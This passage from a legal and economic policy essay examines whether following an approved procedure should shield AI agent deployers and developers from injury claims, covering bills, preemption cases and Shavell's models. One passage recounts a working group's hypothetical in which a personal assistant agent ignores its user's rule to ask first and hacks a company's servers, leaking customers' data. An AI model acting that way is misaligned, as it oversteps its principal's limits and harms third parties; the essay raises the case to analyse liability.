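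A third proposal could help or hurt claimants. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The bill would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes Reuters' reporting on the talks. As of mid-September, nobody had published the bill's text.

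The wording of that override could matter more than the duty of care. In the catheter case, the Supreme Court read a ban on different state "requirements" to include duties under tort law. If Congress used the same word and the government reviewed each model closely before release, a developer might argue that the review barred injury claims too. A clause preserving state tort claims would make that argument much harder, though after *Geier* it might not defeat the argument entirely. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June draft that takes a different approach. It would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". On its face, that wording would not affect ordinary negligence claims against deployers.

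The measures differ in what a company must do to earn protection:

| Measure | Effect on private injury claims | Protects deployers? | Are documents alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled) | Would bar claims for critical harm | Only those that trained a frontier model | Almost; the developer must also follow its own protocol before release |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | None | No | No protection to earn |
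| Ohio Data Protection Act (law) | Defense to data-breach claims in tort | Yes | No; the business must follow its program |
| Texas AI act (law) | None; defense against the state only | Yes, against the state | No; the company must substantially comply with a framework and find the violation itself |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (law) | None | No | No protection to earn |
| California SB 813 (as introduced) | Defense for certified developers | No | No; an outside body must certify |
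| RISE Act (bill) | Immunity for errors in professional use | No | Nearly; the developer must also avoid recklessness and fraud |
| California AB 316 (law) | Removes the autonomy defense | No | No protection to earn |

The table omits the CLAIM Act, the Hawley–Murphy bill and the Senate draft because they mainly impose duties or liability.

### The federal government's position

The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws but has come to favor lawsuits. In March 2026 it urged Congress to override state laws on AI development, PPC Land reports. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that by October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks were arguing that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. President Trump added that the Justice Department should step in if models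 got out of hand.

This policy depends on courts being able to decide who is responsible, and they have few precedents. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to use against harm from AI agents. A model's behavior depends on both the developer that trained it and the company that gave it instructions. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it "remains unsettled" whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

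In such a dispute, the developer could use the property manager's own compliance record to argue that the manager's policy was at fault, not the agent. A developer that expects to make this argument has good reason to build detailed logging into its agents, and a deployer should find out who else can read those logs.

The administration has also used threats to get companies to disclose incidents. On October 9 its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to report security incidents immediately and fix them or face unspecified consequences. In November the task force reportedly changed its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* cites an unnamed official as saying that agencies were advised to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they voluntarily report critical incidents. These details may be unreliable,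 because Emergent is an app-building software company, not a news organization, and its article dates the meeting it describes both to November 14, a Saturday, and to a Thursday.

Even if the account is accurate, the advice concerns only how agencies treat companies that report incidents. It doesn't create a defense in court, and a federal agency's promise not to penalize a company would not waive the claims of people the incident hurt. Unlike SB 3444, which rewards companies for publishing a plan in advance, it would reward them for admitting that something had gone wrong. A deployer would still need legal advice before reporting an incident, since an injured person's lawyer might later obtain the report.

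## Four liability rules compared

A legislature could let a compliance record end a claim, create a presumption, count as evidence, or have no effect. The earlier cases include examples of each. The table applies the five questions to the main cases and to the heating policy.

| Case | Who approved? | Did they examine the risk? | Free to do more? | What did compliance do? | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
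| Flammable pajamas (*Gryc*) | Congress, using an industry test | No | Yes | Counted as evidence | – |
| English-only aspirin warning (*Ramirez*) | FDA | Yes, the court inferred | Yes | Ended the claim | Unusual circumstances |
| Minivan seat belt (*Milburn*) | Federal highway safety agency | Yes | Yes | Created a presumption | Inadequate standard; misleading the agency |
| Michigan drug immunity (repealed) | FDA | Not necessarily | Often | Ended the claim | Bribery; deliberate deception |
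| Pacemaker lead (*Lohr*) | FDA, by clearance | No, only equivalence | Yes | Did not stop the claim | – |
| Heart catheter (*Riegel*) | FDA, by full approval | Yes | Very little | Ended the design and label claims | Departures from the approval |
| Anti-nausea drug (*Wyeth*) | FDA | Barely | Yes | Did not stop the claim | Clear evidence of an FDA refusal |
| Generic stomach drug (*Mensing*) | FDA | Made no difference | No | Ended the claim | – |
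| Weedkiller (*Durnell*) | EPA | Yes, repeatedly | Not without approval | Ended the label claim | Design claims |
| Helicopter hatch (*Boyle*) | US military | Required for the defense | Not under the contract | Can end the claim | Undisclosed dangers |
| Missing airbag (*Geier*) | Department of Transportation | Yes | Yes | Ended the claim | – |
| Rear lap belt (*Williamson*) | Department of Transportation | Yes, mainly the cost | Yes | Did not stop the claim | – |
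| Stolen payment (*Choice Escrow*) | Bank and customer | Yes | Yes | Shifted the loss to the customer | Bad faith; theft unconnected to the customer |
| EU product rules | Lawmakers | Varies | Usually | Counts as evidence | Full defense if the law caused the defect |
| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled) | The developer | Not necessarily | Yes | Would have ended the claim | Intent or recklessness |
| Heating policy | The property manager | No | Yes | Evidence at most | – |

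Whenever existing law fully protected a defendant, another party had approved the defendant's conduct. That party was usually a federal agency, but in the bank's case it was the customer who lost the money.

Freedom to do more only partly explains the results. The makers of the catheter, the weedkiller and the generic drug had little or no such freedom, and they won. Honda and the aspirin maker could have done more but still won, because the courts concluded that a regulator had considered the precaution and deliberately left it optional. The pajama maker could also have done more, but it lost because no regulator had made such a decision about cotton nightwear. Mazda's regulator had considered the safer belt but declined to require it mainly because of the cost, and that decision was not enough to protect Mazda.

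The generic drug and Michigan's immunity are the hardest to justify, because both protected companies whether or not the FDA had studied the danger.

Several of the exceptions concern concealment from the officials who gave the approval. In most of the cases in the table, a signed record would have proved that the defendant had complied, which the parties already agreed on.

### A $2 check under each rule

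The choice of rule affects how much care a deployer takes. Suppose that for every 10,000 times the property manager's agent shuts off the heat, four tenants fall ill, at a cost of $50,000 each. The agent could first ask whether anyone in the building depends on the heating. This check would cost $2 per shut-off and reduce the number who fall ill from four to one. Over 10,000 shut-offs, it would cost $20,000 and prevent $150,000 of harm, so a careful manager would pay for it.

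Under a complete bar, the deployer pays nothing for the injuries whether or not it buys the check, so it has no liability reason to buy it. The tenants bear the full $200,000.

If the record is only evidence and the court applies negligence law well, a deployer that skips the check pays $200,000 in damages. A deployer that buys the check has taken reasonable care and pays only the check's $20,000 cost, so it has reason to buy it. The one tenant who still falls ill receives no damages.

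Under a rebuttable presumption, let *q* be the probability that claimants overcome it. Skipping the check then costs *q* × $200,000 on average, and the deployer buys the check when

*q* × $200,000 > $20,000, or *q* > 10%.

Claimants can rebut Utah's presumption with the same proof that establishes a defect, so it would probably keep *q* above that level, though the Texas version might not.

Under strict liability, the record has no effect unless it bears on whether there was a defect or what caused the harm. The deployer pays $200,000 without the check and $70,000 with it, including $50,000 for the remaining injury, so it buys the check. Every injured tenant receives compensation.

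Now suppose each check costs $16, perhaps because a person has to phone every tenant. The checks then cost $160,000 in total and still prevent only $150,000 of harm, so they are no longer worthwhile. A deployer that fears courts will wrongly hold it liable may buy them anyway, and will do so if the probability of that mistake is above 80%, because $160,000 is 80% of $200,000.

| Rule | Does the deployer buy a $2 check? | Does it buy a $16 check? |
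|---|---|---|
| Complete bar | No | No |
| Rebuttable presumption | If claimants succeed more than 10% of the time | Only if they wrongly succeed more than 80% of the time |
| Evidence only, with an accurate court | Yes | No |
| No effect, with strict liability | Yes | No |

These results assume that the deployer knows the figures, cares only about its average costs and can pay any judgment. They also assume that every injured tenant sues, that a careful deployer pays no damages for negligence, and that a careless one pays for all four injuries. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of tort law, uses the same all-or-nothing model of negligence.

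If courts charge a careless deployer only for the three injuries that the check would have prevented, the 10% threshold rises to 13.3%. The deployer then never buys the $16 checks, because in total they cost more than even certain liability of $150,000. The rule on causation supports these figures. But if nobody can tell which of the four tenants would have fallen ill anyway, each has a 75% chance of being someone the check would have protected, and a civil court might find for all four.

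The chance of a lawsuit also matters. If only one in twelve injured tenants sues, expected damages fall to about $16,700, and even if courts decide every case correctly, liability gives the deployer no reason to spend $20,000 on the check. But even under a complete bar, a deployer might buy the check for reasons unrelated to liability, such as keeping its tenants.

Negligence law also lets deployers act too often, which Shavell calls an excessive level of activity. Even with the $2 check, each shut-off causes $5 of expected harm, so it costs society $7, but the careful deployer pays only $2. It will therefore shut off the heat for a minor winter repair that saves it $4, even though waiting until summer would be better overall. Strict liability prevents this by making the deployer pay the other $5. A complete bar makes the problem worse, because the deployer pays nothing toward harm that averages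 $20 per shut-off.

### Combining regulation and liability

The example treats the approved procedure as fixed, but a regulator also has to decide how strict to make it. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) analyzes how that decision depends on whether injured people can sue.

In the model, a party spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would cause harm *h*. The ideal amount of care minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Each party knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across parties.

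With liability alone, each party minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

Here *q* is the probability that a victim sues and *y* is the party's assets. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a party can't pay more than it has. Parties take too little care if some victims don't sue or the harm exceeds their assets. But more dangerous parties generally still take more care than safer ones.

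Under regulation alone, every party must meet the same standard. That standard suits a party of average risk, but it makes safer parties spend too much on precautions and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

Using regulation and liability together is often better than using either alone. Shavell (1983), in the working-paper version of *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives an example in which harm is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. If victims sue 90% of the time and each party has assets of $80,000, the best standard falls to $70. This standard affects only parties that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of lawsuits makes the others spend more than $70. If victims sue only half the time and each party has assets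 of $60,000, liability is too weak to add anything, and the best standard returns to $86.12.

A complete bar would upset this balance. Suppose a regulator sets the standard at $70, expecting lawsuits to push dangerous firms beyond it, and the legislature then makes compliance a full defense. Every firm can now stop at $70, which is less than the regulator would have required had it known that nobody could sue. A presumption lowers the chance that a claim succeeds, so it has a similar but weaker effect. In this model, a bar leaves safety unchanged only where lawsuits were not influencing care, and even there victims lose their compensation.

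Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that firms do not. In one version of the example, the best standard rises from $70 to $81 when the danger is greater than firms believe. A procedure that a deployer writes for itself adds no such outside knowledge.

A companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), identifies four factors that help decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether victims will sue, and administrative costs. A property manager knows its tenants better than any regulator could and can probably pay for one illness, which favors liability. But tenants may never learn why the heat went off, which weakens the case for liability unless they can see the records.

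### Arguments for protection

The model leaves out mistakes by courts, which are central to the economic case for protection in Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. Suppose a safe product has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million accident. If a court would wrongly blame the firm in 20% of these cases, the expected cost of the court's errors is

0.01 × 0.2 × $5 million = $10,000.

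A firm that expects a profit of $8,000 will stay out of the market, even if its product would be worth $100,000 to users and the expected harm is $50,000.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer would have a regulator classify firms in advance and limit the liability of those it finds safe. The regulator will sometimes mistake an unsafe firm for a safe one. Compliance should end liability if such firms would still do more good than harm without extra precautions; otherwise, it should only reduce damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest full protection might suit vaccines but not airplanes.

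The argument holds only if the public gains much more from the activity than the firm does, the government cannot subsidize the firm instead, and regulators are reasonably good at telling safe firms from unsafe ones. A property manager keeps much of the savings from automated maintenance, so it needs little encouragement, and no regulator has examined its agent. The argument might be stronger for an agent that diagnoses patients in areas without doctors.

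Another reason to protect deployers who comply is regulators' expertise. Shavell accepts that a regulator may understand technical health and environmental risks better than private parties do. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that regulators can lack information that companies have and may not keep up with fast-changing technology. The paper accepts that a legislature may let compliance end liability but urges legislatures to "proceed carefully".

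Another argument concerns *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an accident was more predictable once one knows that it happened, as jurors always do. Justice Scalia had a similar concern about juries in the catheter case. The $16 check suggests that this bias must be very strong before it leads a deployer to waste money on care, though a weaker bias can still make the deployer pay damages it does not owe.

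A dated record of what the deployer knew could help jurors resist hindsight bias without giving the deployer immunity. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using evidence in this way. Courts would treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care and use it to trace responsibility to the people who made and used the system.

Protecting deployers who prove they followed an authorized procedure would give them a reason to keep good records. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, such as running safety tests and reporting incidents. They suggest that a firm that properly uses a government-approved system could get a rebuttable presumption of compliance when a regulator brings a case. A stronger version would treat proper use as conclusive proof of reasonable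 care, which would block negligence suits. A firm would lose its protection if it gave the system incomplete or misleading information.

The conclusive version goes too far, because a system can correctly verify that a firm met every rule even when the rules omitted the danger that hurt someone. A legislature can also encourage good records without it, as the EU does by presuming a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence.

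### Arguments against protection

Approved procedures go out of date. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) warns that new AI capabilities could make an audit obsolete within weeks or months. Supporters of liability protection can answer that approvals could expire, though an approval that expires sooner gives a company less certainty.

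Whoever approves the procedure may also be too lenient. Haykel worries that private certifiers competing for clients would be, and doubts that a state attorney general would have the technical knowledge to notice. Van der Merwe and colleagues think companies will find it harder to influence courts across many states than one central agency, although they note that industry has long lobbied to change tort law too. O'Keefe and Frazier want several companies to supply compliance systems so that prices stay low. Haykel's concern also applies to these suppliers, so the regulator would have to test each one against a fixed standard.

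A complete bar also encourages box-ticking, because a company gains nothing in court from doing more than the procedure requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that under negligence law, a company that meets every regulation may still be liable for ignoring a safety practice that most of its industry follows. A statute could require good faith as well as compliance, as the bank transfer rules do, but judging good faith brings back some of the uncertainty that the protection was supposed to remove.

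The most serious objection to immunity is that injured people would go without compensation. Haykel argues that while AI safety practices are still immature, immunity would let developers benefit from releasing risky products and leave the public without legal recourse.

Supporters could reply that tort law already fails many victims, which is a good reason to improve compensation but doesn't justify ending claims that would otherwise succeed. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a thief steals someone's bank login with an AI system's help, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Court cases can take years, and some harms exceed any company's ability to pay. Haykel adds that in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, claimants who were even 1% at fault recover nothing. A deployer there could use its log to show that the user ignored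 a warning, and win without any special protection for compliance.

Protection can also be partial. One of Haykel's suggestions is to cap damages. In the heating example, with a cap of $10,000 per injury, a deployer that skipped the $2 check would still owe $40,000 in damages, so it would pay for the check. The incentive disappears only if the cap is $5,000 or less. But under the $10,000 cap, a tenant with a $50,000 injury would recover only a fifth of the loss.

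### Harm despite everyone's safeguards

Sometimes an agent causes harm even though nobody was careless. IMDA's working group imagined a user called Alice, whose personal assistant agent can open a document containing her card details. She always tells it to ask her before taking any high-impact action. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class at midnight, but the document is unavailable because the company that stores it is doing maintenance. The agent hacks into the company's servers, disrupting its service and exposing other customers' files. Thieves use the leaked data to steal some of these customers' identities.

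The agent's written reasoning shows that it would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up. (The group cautioned that such reasoning does not always reveal why a model acted.)

The group thought everyone involved might have taken reasonable care, in which case negligence law would leave the losses with the storage company and its customers. Alice's agent broke its instructions, so a rule protecting agents that followed their procedure would not apply to it. But negligence law can also leave victims uncompensated when an agent behaves perfectly. Even after the property manager buys the $2 check, one tenant in every 10,000 shut-offs falls ill and recovers nothing.

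Members disagreed about strict liability for such cases. It would spare victims from tracing a fault through several companies' systems. But some members worried that it would expose companies to unlimited claims and treat those that invested in safeguards the same as those that didn't. Others answered that even responsible companies chose to release agents they knew to be unpredictable.

The two groups of companies would pay different amounts. In the heating example, a strictly liable deployer that buys the $2 check pays $130,000 less in total than one that does not. The worry about unlimited claims is more serious, because one agent could expose millions of files. The group discussed applying strict liability only to high-risk or consumer uses, capping damages, or limiting claims to people within one or two steps of the agent's action.

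### A conditional presumption

A legislature could also offer protection that depends on the quality of both the procedure and the record. A deployer that followed its procedure would be entitled to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if it met six conditions:

1. **Outside approval.** A public body, or a certifier that the deployer neither chose nor paid, approved the procedure.
2. **Review of the specific risk.** The approver considered the danger that came about and the precaution the claimant says was missing.
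3. **Independent completeness checks.** Someone compared the agent's log with a record the agent does not write.
4. **Disclosure of known dangers.** The deployer did reasonable testing, and reported what it knew before approval and what it learned afterward.
5. **Expiry.** The approval was still current when the harm occurred.
6. **Access for claimants.** The injured person could get the relevant records in an understandable form.

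Most of the earlier attempts to rely on compliance would fail this test. The pajama maker would fail the second condition, and SB 3444 did not require the first. The Post Office's evidence against its subpostmasters would fail the access requirement. Honda's seat belt would come much closer to passing, because a regulator had studied its risks.

The bank in *Choice Escrow* would fail the first condition, but its protection depended on its customer's informed choice instead.

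The heating policy fails the first two conditions. Suppose instead that a city housing agency reviews shut-off procedures. It studies the danger to frail tenants and requires the agent to consult a register and message every household. It decides against phone calls because they would prevent too little harm to justify the cost of $16 per shut-off. The boiler's controller keeps its own log, which an outside auditor compares with the agent's. The firm reports every ambulance call. The approval lasts two years.

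A tenant who misses the message and falls ill would then face a presumption that the firm did not need to phone. The tenant could rebut it by showing, for example, that the firm knew the tenant could not read. Unlike rebutting the Texas presumption, this would not require a witness who understands how the agency makes its rules.

The presumption is useful here because the missing precaution was not worth its cost. If an AI caller later cuts the price to $2, the agency's decision will be out of date, and the agency will have to reconsider it at expiry. Until then, a complete bar on liability would protect the firm no matter what it had learned about an individual tenant.

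The conditions would cost money, and few agencies are ready to review such procedures. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest delaying expensive rules with an "automatability trigger", under which a law takes effect only once AI tools can do the necessary compliance work below a set price. In one of their examples, checking a model must cost at most $10,000 and give the wrong answer at most 1% of the time. A legislature could apply the same idea to completeness checks. Until the trigger was met, deployers would have no presumption, and their records would count as ordinary evidence.

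The disclosure condition could also conflict with the Supreme Court's bone screw decision if a federal agency gave the approvals. Congress would then need to say clearly that claimants may prove concealment in state court.

### Insurance and compensation funds

This presumption would still leave some people without compensation, including those who fell ill even though the deployer took every sensible precaution. Haykel suggests no-fault funds, which pay anyone who proves they suffered a harm the fund covers. The US vaccine injury program has paid more than $4 billion in this way since the 1980s. Another federal fund pays victims of oil spills when the responsible company cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from that company.

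Nobody has enough data on the harm agents do to set an AI fund's charges with confidence. If joining is voluntary, the safest companies may stay out to avoid subsidizing riskier ones. Companies may also take less care if the fund pays for their accidents, a problem known as *moral hazard*.

In the heating example, a deployer's incentive to buy the check depends on how the fund sets its fees. Expected harm is $20 per shut-off without the check and $5 with it. If every deployer pays the same flat fee, buying the check saves the deployer nothing. If the fee equals expected harm, the check saves the deployer $15, so the deployer correctly buys it at $2 and leaves it out at $16. A fund that charges by risk therefore gives deployers the same incentives as strict liability, and it guarantees payment to every injured tenant.

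Such a fund would need evidence of which deployers actually run the check. A complete and reliable compliance record could provide it, and would earn the deployer a lower fee without taking anything away from the tenant. Liability insurers could use the records in the same way, but a deployer has little reason to buy liability insurance if a complete bar already protects it from claims.

### Moving the loss to developers

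If the law protects deployers, developers could be liable instead. Haykel argues that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, often the developer, who controls the agent's design, training and safeguards. Haykel would consider presuming a developer liable if the claimant showed that an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice caused the injury. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it had met the standards.

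IMDA's group agreed that developers have the most control over a model's general behavior. But it noted that developers have limited knowledge of how each customer will use the model, and that deployers are better placed to guard against the risks of a particular task.

The property manager can run the check for $2. A developer would first have to find out who lives in every building where customers use its agent. Making the developer pay would improve safety only if the developer then required its customers to run the check, and holding the manager liable achieves that more directly.

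Alice's agent is different because a developer could train its model not to hack into other companies' servers, which would benefit every user. Alice had already told the agent to ask before doing anything drastic, and she could hardly have watched it all night. Developers should therefore bear more of the loss when an agent breaks a sound procedure, and deployers should bear more when it follows a poor one. A reliable record would help a court tell these cases apart.

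IMDA's group considered requiring one company to pay first and then recover contributions from the others, so that victims would not have to wait while companies argue over their shares. It recognized that choosing this company would be difficult. The deployer is usually the easiest for an injured tenant to identify, but it may be much smaller than the developer.

Haykel also describes a shield that would block only claims by people who chose to use the product. A developer could then be immune from the property manager's claims, but not from the tenant's. Deployers could likewise be protected against claims by customers who knowingly accepted a procedure, but not against claims by bystanders. Without such a limit, the tenant could have nobody to sue under a statute that protected deployers for following their procedures and developers for publishing their safety documents.
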